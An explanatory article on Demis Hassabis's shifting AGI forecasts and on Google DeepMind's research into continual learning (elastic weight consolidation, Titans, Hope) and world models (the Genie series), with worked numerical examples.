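# Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind on Continual Learning and World Models for AGI

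## What Hassabis says is missing, and when he expects AGI

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and led it until August 2026. He was a chess prodigy, helped design the video game *Theme Park* at 17, and later earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience on how the hippocampus fits new memories in among old ones. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI group in 2023. The combined lab, Google DeepMind, builds Gemini, the family of general-purpose models behind Google's assistant and much of its search engine. Its most celebrated systems are narrower. In 2016 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting protein structures. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) opens with these two milestones. Hassabis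 shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

DeepMind has aimed from the start to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions vary widely, and Hassabis sets the bar high, requiring a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can. He explained what "all" includes in an interview with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, published in full in Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*. He said the system should be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity; solving a problem someone else had posed would not be enough. It should also be able to found a genre of art, as Picasso did, and have physical intelligence, the control that athletes have over their bodies. When Kantrowitz suggested that this sounded like superintelligence, Hassabis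 disagreed, because individual people have done all of these things with ordinary human brains. He reserves "superintelligence" for what no brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, defines AGI more briefly, as "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has", and leaves out athletes and robots.

A model like Gemini is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. It does this over trillions of tokens, and similar methods work for images and video. A large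 part of the next stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well for mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers. Much of the recent gain in "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, comes from post-training.

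After the company releases the model, its weights normally stop changing. If a user corrects the model on Monday, the weights are still the same on Tuesday. The correction survives only if it is still in the context window, the material the model can take into account at one time, or if other software has saved a note of it and feeds it back in. Released systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. On Google DeepMind's own podcast in December 2025, Hassabis said of these systems that "they don't continue to learn out in the world like we would".

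"Scaling" means improving models with known methods by adding computing power, data and weights. Over a wide range, the error a model makes in predicting text falls roughly as a power of the computing power C spent on training: error ≈ a × C^(−b), where a and b are constants measured by experiment. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%, and each further 11% cut requires another tenfold increase. Scaling can therefore bring steady progress even as returns diminish, which is a large part of what Hassabis has been saying about it.

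### Scaling, and "one or two" breakthroughs

Hassabis has never accepted that scaling hit a wall. Asked about it on the December 2025 podcast, he complained that people think of returns as either exponential or zero, when there is a lot of room between the two. He considered Gemini 3, then new, a significant improvement and well worth the investment, though scores were no longer doubling on every benchmark. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Harry Stebbings, in an interview that Versolexis transcribed, that early generations of language models almost doubled in performance. That pace had to slow, he said, but the smaller returns since then have been "still very substantial". He thinks models can make up for any shortage of training text by generating their own data, especially in coding and mathematics, where a checker can reject wrong answers. He also told Kantrowitz at Davos that today's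 models have a "huge capability overhang", meaning abilities that nobody, including their makers, has yet found a use for.

Hassabis is sure that large foundation models, such as Gemini, will be a key component of AGI, but he is unsure whether they will be the only one. That puts him at odds with Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who regards large language models as a dead end. After Davos, Fortune (2026) described both men as experts who deny that language models are a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis did say at Davos that today's systems are "nowhere near" it, but he expects their descendants to be part of the system that reaches it.

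He is much less sure that anything new is needed. In December 2025, at a San Francisco summit covered in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he guessed that AGI would need "one or two" more breakthroughs in addition to scaling, each on the level of AlphaGo or the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies nearly every large language model. At Davos he still leaned that way "if you were to push me". By 29 April 2026, in *How to Build the Future* (2026), a live podcast interview by the start-up investor Y Combinator, he had moved to "about 50-50" between existing techniques reaching AGI with incremental innovation and one or two big ideas being left to find.

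The third part is how Hassabis deals with that uncertainty. On the December podcast he said that "effectively" half of Google DeepMind's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation, and that he is betting that both will be needed. This split is a rough description, not a budget. The two halves also overlap, since he told Kantrowitz a month later that scaling up "also involves innovation".

### The record of forecasts

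Hassabis gave his latest forecast to the reporter Ben Cohen for an October 2026 profile in the *Wall Street Journal*. It was widely reported. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) and *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026) both say he shortened his estimate from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), traces the longer figure to a June appearance at Stanford's business school. A fuller record has to include what he told Axios (2026) in May, after Google's developer conference I/O, and go back at least to an interview in Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. In the table, the years in brackets convert "years from now" into dates, and a dash marks an occasion with no reported list.

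| Date and occasion | What he called missing | Forecast for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | — | "As soon as 10 years" (2034) |
| January 2025, interview with Kantrowitz | Reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency, inventing hypotheses | Three to five years (2028–2030) |
| December 2025, Axios summit and Google DeepMind podcast | One or two breakthroughs; consistency, good use of thinking time, a sense of its own uncertainty, continual learning | Five to ten years, at the summit (2030–2035) |
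| January 2026, Davos, interview with Kantrowitz | Continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, long-term reasoning and planning; also true invention and physical skill | Five to ten years (2031–2036) |
| 29 April 2026, Y Combinator | Continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, consistency | "2030 or something like this" |
| May 2026, Axios, after Google I/O | — | 2030 as central estimate, 2029 possible |
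| June 2026, Stanford, reported by 澎湃新闻 | — | Three to five years, give or take one (2029–2031) |
| July 2026, essay by Hassabis | None named | "Only a few short years away" |
| October 2026, *Wall Street Journal*, reported by Kanchwala and InternetUA | Consistent thinking, original ideas | Two to three years (2028–2029) |

Hassabis's forecast has gone up and down. He was already saying three to five years in January 2025, went back to five to ten by the end of that year, and shortened it again in 2026. The October 2026 window, late 2028 to late 2029, falls within the one he gave in January 2025, so someone who had planned around that earlier forecast would have had no reason to change plans. Kanchwala noticed that other outlets cited longer figures from early 2026 and called the trajectory disputed. Hassabis gave all of these numbers in interviews, which resolves most of the dispute.

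The detour in his forecasts may partly reflect how he defined AGI. He said immediately before giving the Davos figure that it was for a system that could found a school of painting and move like an athlete. The definition cannot fully explain the detour, since in January 2025 he was already asking for a machine that could invent Go or come up with relativity. Loose phrasing in live conversation probably explains some of it too. Later in the same Davos interview, he wondered aloud how soon AI would transform the world: "Is it two years or five years?"

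Hassabis also meant his later statements to prompt action. At I/O he said that humanity stands in the "foothills of the singularity", and he told Axios afterwards that he had picked "a little bit provocative" terms to get governments and economists to prepare. His July essay proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models before release. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration and rival labs on the proposal, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). This doesn't mean that he doubts his dates, but it makes his wording a poor guide to how much his estimate changed from month to month.

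Hassabis's lists of what AI still lacks have changed less than his predicted dates for AGI. Memory and consistency recur from January 2025 onwards. The first list included reasoning in general, but by 2026 he had narrowed this to *long-term* reasoning. World models, which predict how an environment will change, don't appear on every list, but at Davos he called them essential for planning over long periods in the physical world.

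His co-founder Shane Legg, the lab's chief AGI scientist, makes separate forecasts for "minimal" and full AGI. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast episode from the same month as Hassabis's "five to ten years", Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade. Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, a summary of the episode, describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do. Legg listed reasoning, continual learning and visual understanding as weak points, which was close to Hassabis's list. So in December 2025 the two founders roughly agreed about full AGI, and much of the apparent gap between "2028" and "the 2030s" came from different definitions. Legg's forecast also makes Hassabis's October 2026 forecast look bolder, if Hassabis still means full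 AGI, because it puts full AGI at about the date by which Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance.

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair, and also chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and that the lab had lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper, Hassabis's fellow Nobel laureate, to Anthropic. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close. Kavukcuoglu now decides day to day how to balance scaling and innovation. His first interview in the job, The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First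 Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*, was about how Google is carrying out its AI strategy and when autonomous systems will arrive.

Hassabis and Legg direct the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI, with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), the institute conceded in its September launch essay that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, and added, "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". Legg said in the same week that it was too early to declare AGI achieved.

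### Does the list fit the forecast?

Sceptics have pointed out a tension between the capabilities Hassabis says are missing and his timeline for AGI. In January 2025 he named several open research problems, said there were "quite a few" missing capabilities, and almost immediately afterwards put AGI three to five years away. The problems are old, and researchers were already publishing on one of them, hierarchical planning in reinforcement learning, in the early 1990s. The list may also be incomplete. On the December 2025 podcast he said that each of the models' trivial errors can be fixed "and then you can see what's left". AI researchers have also made premature promises of human-level machines since the 1950s.

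The sceptics suggest forecasting each missing capability separately instead of forecasting AGI as a whole. Suppose there are four missing capabilities, and each has an 80% chance of arriving within three years. If they are independent, the chance of getting all four in that time is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%, so a forecaster who is optimistic about each one should still expect at least one to be missing.

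The best reply is that Hassabis does not think the items are independent, or that each needs its own discovery. His list describes what a finished system must be able to do, but he thinks researchers may have to invent only one or two new things, and perhaps none. "I don't think it's more than one or two", he said at Y Combinator. He also said that one or two tweaks might fix the reasoning failures he sees when he plays chess against Gemini. If a single advance in memory also led to continual learning and longer planning, multiplying the items' separate probabilities would badly understate the odds. The age of a problem is also weak evidence that it will stay unsolved. Hassabis has seen this himself, since protein structure prediction had been open for fifty years when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved it.

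This reply removes the contradiction but doesn't make the forecast likely. In April he gave even odds on whether known methods suffice or a new idea is needed. If p is the chance of AGI within three years in the first case and q the chance in the second, the overall chance is (p + q)/2, which is better than even only if p and q add up to more than one. If p is 90%, q has to be just over 10%, but if p is 60%, q has to be over 40%, which is high for an idea nobody has had yet. The transformer appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT, which showed the public what it could do, came out more than five years later. Labs would surely move faster today, because they have far more computing power and routinely look for such ideas. Still, the forecast depends mostly on how likely AGI is within three years if scaling and ordinary engineering are enough.

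Hassabis has given one reason for thinking that p is rising. In May he told Axios that he had grown more confident because "we can see agents really happening now". Agents are systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. He described "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make the engineers who build the next models much more productive. If that continues, researchers will get more done in the three years from 2026 than they used to in three years, and how long the problems have been open will matter less. A month earlier, at Y Combinator, he was less enthusiastic. He said people were setting dozens of agents running for 40 hours, and he was not sure he had yet seen output that justified the effort. He also thought that the lack of continual learning, the first item on his list, was one of the things keeping agents from doing whole tasks. If so, it would also slow the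 process that is supposed to bring AGI sooner.

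## Continual learning after a model is deployed

In the interview that Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis said that nobody has quite figured out how to add new learning to a system that a lab has spent months training. A few months earlier, Google had released Personal Intelligence, a feature that tailors Gemini to its user, and at Davos Hassabis told Kantrowitz that it was only "baby steps". He wanted a technique that "actually changes the model over time", which would go deeper than putting a user's data in the context window, and he said that this problem was still open.

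### Context, notes and weights

Suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant to write invoices, and the bookkeeper tells it that one client pays in euros. The correction can affect the next invoice in three different ways.

A model that has been told to write invoices in euros does so while the correction is in its context window, but the effect ends with the conversation. Software can also save the correction as a note, then search its notes before the next job and add the right one to the context. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites many such systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM. They work only if the search finds the right note, and only for lessons that someone can write down. The third way is to train the network on the correction, which changes its weights so that it uses euros without a reminder. This is what Hassabis means by continual learning.

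A note is fine for recording a currency, but less useful for capturing the judgement of a bookkeeper who has handled five hundred invoices and can see that one looks wrong before working out why.

Hassabis argued in April 2026, in the conversation published as Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, that longer context windows would not close the gap. He compared the context window to working memory, in which people hold about seven digits and models hold a million tokens or more. But developers put everything in it, including things that are unimportant or wrong. Even if a machine could store it all perfectly, finding what matters for the decision at hand would still take computation. A million tokens also covers only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, an assistant that watched its owner's 16 waking hours would take in 48 million tokens a day and 1.4 billion in a month. A standard transformer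 compares every token with every earlier one, so going from 20 minutes to a month would multiply the comparisons by about two million. The interviewer called current workarounds "duct tape", and Hassabis agreed.

Hassabis would rather copy the brain, which he studied for his doctorate. During sleep, especially REM sleep, the brain replays important episodes and works some of their content into what it already knows, a process neuroscientists call consolidation. DeepMind borrowed replay for DQN, its 2013 program for playing Atari games, which stored its experiences and trained on them repeatedly.

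### Why new training erases old skills

A lab could keep training a released model on whatever its users tell it. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills when it trains on something new.

A network with a single weight, y = wx, shows how training on a new task can make a network forget an old one. The best weight is 2 for task A and −1 for task B. The error on each task is the squared distance from its best weight, so it is (w − 2)² for A and (w + 1)² for B. After training on A, w is 2 and the error on A is 0. If the network is then trained only on B, each step moves w towards −1, because B's data contains no information about A. When w reaches −1, the error on A has risen from 0 to 9.

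One fix is to add a penalty for moving w away from its old value, c(w − 2)², to B's loss, where c sets how much the old skill counts. The sum (w + 1)² + c(w − 2)² is smallest at w = (2c − 1)/(1 + c). With c = 1, that gives w = 0.5 and an error of 2.25 on each task. With c = 4, it gives w = 1.4, which cuts the error on A to 0.36 but raises the error on B to 5.76. Changing c lowers the error on one task only by raising it on the other, because A needs w = 2 and B needs w = −1.

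Adding a second weight makes it possible for the network to learn both tasks. Let y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A the inputs are (1, 0) and the right answer is 2; in task B they are (1, 1) and the right answer is −1. Training on A leaves w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. Ordinary training on B then moves both weights equally, to w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −1.5, which gives the right answer on B but raises the squared error on A to 2.25. Since w₂ has no effect on A, the network could instead get both tasks exactly right by keeping w₁ at 2 and moving w₂ to −3. To keep both skills, it needs a spare weight, an input that distinguishes the tasks, and a way to find which weight is spare.

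Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, offered a way to find out. Hassabis was one of the authors, all but one of whom worked at DeepMind. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, trains on task B with this loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,i)²

Here θᵢ is the i-th weight, θ*_A,i is its value after training on A, and λ has the same role as c. The new factor, Fᵢ, comes from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information and estimates how sharply the error on A rises when weight i changes. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, and the spring is stiffer the more A depends on that weight. In the two-weight example F₂ is zero, so w₂ can move to −3 without penalty. Large networks have many such weights. The DeepMind team relied on this, because when a network has more weights than a task needs, there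 is probably a good solution for B close to the one for A.

They tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned a long sequence of tasks with only modest growth in error. They then trained one agent on ten Atari games in turn, counting 1 point for each game it played at human level. The total stayed below 1 without the method, but the agent learned several games with it. The agent also relied on a module that recognised which game was being played, a few weights reserved for each game, and separate replay stores. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming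 catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, also used altered digits and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

Replay avoids the problem by mixing old examples with new ones, so that training improves both skills together. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the store of old examples grows with every task. Neither method suits a chatbot very well, because its millions of conversations aren't divided into tasks and some of what users tell it is false.

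### Titans, a memory that learns while it reads

Google's best-known recent work on learning after deployment comes from Google Research, a separate group from Google DeepMind. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) adds a small neural network to a transformer-style model to serve as its memory. The memory's weights keep changing as the model processes its input, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

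For each token x_t, two fixed layers produce a key k_t and a value v_t, roughly a label and the content filed under it. The memory M tries to produce the value from the key, and its error is the "surprise" loss:

ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t) = ‖M_{t−1}(k_t) − v_t‖²

The memory then changes in two steps:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

The gradient ∇ℓ is large when a token differs from what the memory has stored, so surprising tokens change the memory most. The momentum term, η_t S_{t−1}, carries some of the previous surprise forward, because the sentences after a surprising one often matter even if they are not surprising themselves. The decay factor, α_t, sets how much the memory forgets, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. The model learns during ordinary training to set all three rates, η, θ and α, for each token.

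For example, suppose a memory has one weight, which starts at M = 0 with no momentum, and it receives the pair k = 1, v = 3. The gradient is 2(0 − 3) = −6, so with θ = 0.1 and no decay, the weight moves to 0.6. If the same pair comes again, the gradient shrinks to −4.8. With η = 0.5, the second step is 0.3 from momentum plus 0.48 from new surprise, which brings the weight to 1.38.

The models were small, with 170 million to 760 million weights. In one test, each model had to find a single fact in 16,000 tokens of distracting text. On the hardest version, the best Titans variant scored 95.2%, while three rival designs that also compress what they read scored zero. On BABILong, where the model has to combine facts scattered through very long documents, a Titans model fine-tuned for the test beat both GPT-4 and a Llama model that was about 70 times its size and could search the text. GPT-4 had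 no such fine-tuning, which makes that comparison less impressive. Without decay, the memory module's long-context accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.6%.

These are tests of reading, however, and the knowledge doesn't last. In *Titans + MIRAS*, a post on Google's research blog, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025) describe the design as updating a model's core memory "while it's actively running". That is accurate, but readers could take it to mean that the learning lasts. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up to Titans, states more clearly that once the memory is cleared, typically no lasting learning or skill carries over to a new context. Titans does change weights, but for the bookkeeper it works like a very efficient context window.

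In *Titans Revisited*, an outside team, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), also doubted how much the memory learns. They rebuilt the model from its description because Google had not released the code. Adding the memory consistently improved on attention alone, though the full model did not always beat established rivals. They then froze everything except the memory and let it learn from new news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it then slowly declined. Their version was small and fell short of Google's published scores on another task, so this is weak evidence about Titans at its best. Still, they offer a plausible explanation, which is that the frozen layers that produce the keys and values may not suit a memory that keeps changing.

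### Nested Learning and Hope

The Google group's next paper, *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), addresses how to make new knowledge persist. It compares a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. In a transformer, attention adapts to every token, while the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the long-term knowledge, never change after training. No part of the model updates at a rate between these two.

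Their design, Hope, fills in the middle. It has a self-modifying version of Titans followed by a chain of feed-forward blocks, each with its own update interval. A block with interval C leaves its weights alone for C tokens, then makes one update from everything it processed in that time:

θ ← θ − Σ η_t f(θ; x_t), summed over the last C tokens

where f is the error signal, usually the gradient. Fast blocks adapt quickly and forget quickly, while slow blocks change rarely and hold on to more. If an update wipes something from a fast block, a slower one may still have it, and because training links the blocks' starting weights, the knowledge can find its way back. In the two-weight example, this amounts to keeping a slow copy of w₁.

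For the continual-learning tests, the team built Hope from Meta's open Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. They gave the feed-forward layers different update rates and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. In one test, the model had to sort text into a growing set of categories, such as 77 kinds of banking query, and Hope beat plain in-context learning and elastic weight consolidation. In another, the model had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The ordinary model's scores collapsed, but Hope with three extra levels of memory came close to the ordinary model's scores from learning each language separately.

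The team trained Hope from scratch for language modelling, at 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. At the larger size it averaged 58.0 on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for a strong transformer. It was much worse than the transformer at exact recall, scoring 14.8% against 61.4% when it had to pick the right item from several similar ones in 16,000 tokens. A variant that kept ordinary attention scored 60.8%, so a practical system would probably keep attention and add the slower memories to it. Learning two languages in sequence is also a much smaller test than learning over a year of work. These results show that different update rates can reduce forgetting over a short series of lessons in modest-sized models, but nobody has yet published such a test at the scale of Gemini.

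Work in 2026 has moved towards the sleep Hassabis talks about. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) argue that updating during use, as Hope does, is not enough because it strengthens only what the model happens to recall and doesn't integrate new knowledge with the larger body of old knowledge. They add an offline phase to integrate the two. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), a model uses reinforcement learning to learn which of its layers to update for each new text, with a reward that counts both what it gains and what it forgets.

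*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) has the most practical comparison of ways for a coding assistant to retain knowledge when its context fills up. The usual method, summarising the context and continuing from the summary, preserved 36.8% of the knowledge after three rounds. Training the knowledge into the weights, in a process meant to run overnight, preserved 80.4%, though losing a fifth of what was learned would still be a problem at work. The paper also observes that commercial assistants overwhelmingly leave each user's weights frozen. *Cortex* (October 2026), another method for moving context into weights, still left continual consolidation across tasks to future work.

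Hassabis's remarks are the best public evidence of whether Gemini uses any of this. In April 2026, fifteen months after *Titans*, he still counted continual learning among the unsolved problems. He is unlikely to have said this if Titans or Hope had already given Gemini lasting memory, though Google could be using parts of them to handle long contexts.

### What the Gemini leads expect

Three leaders of the Gemini project discussed the problem in May 2026. Noam Shazeer, who has since left for OpenAI, had expected more progress on continual learning by then. Oriol Vinyals would accept a very reliable way of updating a model's knowledge even if the weights stayed the same. This is a lower standard than the one Hassabis set at Davos, and it seems right for facts, because the bookkeeper only needs the assistant to always remember the word "euros", wherever it is stored.

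Jeff Dean estimated that people learn from data about a thousand times more efficiently than models do. His estimate is about sample efficiency, which people often confuse with continual learning. A model could learn quickly in training and then stop, or it could keep learning after deployment but need thousands of examples for each lesson. Google might manage with the second kind, because it can pool experience from billions of users. The small firm can't, because its bookkeeper will explain the euro rule only once or twice, and by Dean's estimate a model would need ten thousand examples to learn a skill that a person learns from ten. Learning on the job requires both sample efficiency and continual learning, but the tests of Hope mostly measure only continual learning, specifically whether the model retains old lessons.

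### Does AGI need it?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that models need to keep learning after deployment in his 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, while a model is stuck with the abilities it had on release. He compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong.

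Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed on Patel's podcast in 2026. He argued that training on a wide enough range of tasks may produce a model that generalises to most new jobs, and that a long context may supply the details specific to each job. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or some 50 hours of reading, which is more than many new employees read in their first month.

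The performance of agents in late 2026 supports Amodei more than Patel's essay would have suggested. With frozen weights, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved famous conjectures. But programming suits agents unusually well, because nearly everything they need to know about a program is in files they can reread, and they can run tests to check whether they have succeeded. Patel was thinking of jobs that depend on knowledge built up over months and never written down, such as what a particular editor likes. Success at day-long coding tasks is weak evidence that agents can do those jobs. Amodei's argument from generalisation therefore looks stronger than his argument from long context, which still has to account for the information lost in repeated summarising and for Hassabis's point about 20 minutes of video.

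Labs also retrain their models every few months, partly on what they learned from earlier versions. This is a slow kind of continual learning by the whole company. It spreads common lessons to everyone, but it will probably never include the bookkeeper's lessons.

David Silver, then at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued for a bigger change in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They wrote that human data is running out as a source of progress, and that agents should learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards taken from what happens in the world. This has partly happened, since much of models' skill in mathematics and code now comes from reinforcement learning, but nearly all of that experience comes in short episodes before release. SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that improves through its own play in video games, is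 a step towards learning from longer streams of experience. Hassabis pointed Kantrowitz to AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero as DeepMind's best past work on continual learning, and warned that games are much easier than the messy real world.

Part of the dispute is about what AGI means. Amodei asks whether frozen models can do most work, and in software they increasingly seem able to. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that learning is "synonymous with intelligence" and that the "general" in AGI means being able to learn anything. By that standard, a frozen model could do every job in an office and still not be AGI.

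## World models from the first Genie to Genie 4

Hassabis also thinks that AGI needs a world model that can predict the results of actions. On the December 2025 podcast he admitted that language models had learned more about the world from text than he had expected. But much of what people know is hard to put into words, such as how objects move, what happens when they collide and how far to turn a wrist. Psychologists call part of this intuitive physics, and children have much of it before they can talk. Robots would need this kind of knowledge, and so would an assistant in smart glasses that helped the wearer around the house.

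A world model is also useful for planning. Koray Kavukcuoglu describes one as something that predicts how a situation will unfold and bases decisions on the result. For example, a robot clearing a table might have to reach past a full glass to get a plate. Its world model estimates P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if the robot takes action a in state s. Before moving its arm, the robot can simulate reaching straight for the plate, find that the glass would probably tip over, and plan a path around it.

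Hassabis studied the human version of this as a neuroscientist. In 2007, he and three colleagues asked five patients with amnesia from hippocampal damage to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a sandy beach. Four could describe only disconnected fragments of a scene. The group was small, but the finding suggests that the brain uses some of the same machinery to recall the past and to imagine things that haven't happened.

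In June 2026, Hassabis said he doubted that models improving themselves through text and code alone would reach AGI. This qualifies the added confidence he had drawn a month earlier from "soft self-improvement" by coding agents. If he is right, a lab could automate most of its programming and still have to solve the physical side separately.

### How the first Genie learned actions from video

Google DeepMind's main line of world models is called Genie. A world model has to learn which changes an action causes, and the internet has a vast amount of gameplay video but almost no record of which buttons the players pressed. For the first Genie, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024, *Genie*) found a way to infer the actions from the video itself. They collected 55 million 16-second clips of two-dimensional platform games and kept the best 6.8 million, about 30,000 hours.

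A video tokenizer first compresses each 160-by-90-pixel frame into about 900 tokens, choosing each token from a list of 1,024. It learns to do this by rebuilding the original frames from the tokens. The rest of the system can then process video much as a language model processes text.

The latent action model then infers the player's action. An encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and summarizes the change as one of eight codes. A decoder receives only the earlier frames and the code, and predicts the next frame. Eight codes carry just three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture, so training pushes the encoder to use them for the most important change that can't be predicted from the earlier frames. In a platform game, that is usually the character's move. The codes have no labels such as "jump", so a player learns what each one does by trying it, as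 with an unfamiliar controller. The team found that the codes kept the same meanings from one world to another.

The third component, the dynamics model, generates the next frame. It has 10.1 billion of Genie's 10.7 billion weights. During training it receives the tokens of earlier frames and the action codes, with at least half of the input tokens hidden at random, and learns to predict the frames that follow. When someone plays, it fills in each new frame over 25 passes. The tokenizer then turns the result back into pixels, and the player picks another code. The encoder isn't needed during play because the player supplies the actions.

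Genie could turn a photograph or a hand-drawn sketch into a playable world, though the team had trained it only on game footage. Its memory held only 16 frames, at ten frames a second, so it had no record of anything that had been off the screen for more than 1.6 seconds. A smaller version was closer to what Hassabis wants world models for. The team trained it on videos of robot arms without action labels, and it also learned a consistent set of actions and how a bag of crisps deforms.

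### Genie 2 and Genie 3

*Genie 2*, by Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues including Hassabis (2024), moved to three-dimensional worlds and ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. It also switched to a diffusion model, which generates each compressed frame by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. The best-looking ones did not run in real time. The team also published some failures, including a garden where a ghost appeared while the player was doing nothing.

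Genie 3 followed in August 2025. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) described worlds that ran in real time at 24 frames a second and 720p resolution, up from 360p. The worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes, and the model's visual memory went back about one minute. Users could also type in events, such as a change in the weather. Genie 3 generates each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the user's actions, without a three-dimensional map of the world. Its consistency emerged from training.

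At 24 frames a second, one minute of memory holds 1,440 frames and a three-minute session has 4,320, so by the end the model can draw on only the last third of what it has shown. Suppose a user passes a red door at the start, walks away for two minutes and then returns. The model can no longer access the frames with the door and has to generate that part of the world again. The door will be red only if the description or a more recent frame indicates that it should be. A world can therefore look consistent for several minutes as long as the user doesn't return to something last seen more than a minute earlier.

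In January 2026 Google opened *Project Genie*, a website where US subscribers to its most expensive AI plan could build and explore worlds with Genie 3. The site limited each session to 60 seconds, although the model could run for longer.

### Genie 4 and its Gemini helpers

Gemini Omni, a related model that Google introduced in May 2026, generates video and other media from almost any mix of inputs but doesn't provide an environment for an agent to act in. In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a world model that builds on Omni. According to Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, Omni grounds the simulation in how real things look and behave. Genie 4 also generates sound, including dialogue, and lets users move the camera or add characters by typing while the world is running. Subscribers got access on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*,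 2026).

Genie 4 uses a language model for complicated events. Gangwar (2026) explained in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a request into steps, monitors the scene as Genie generates it, and changes the steps if the user does something unplanned. The written plan now preserves some of the world's continuity when the relevant frames are too old, much as saved notes help a chatbot whose weights cannot change. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects more of these "hybrid world models", according to Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026).

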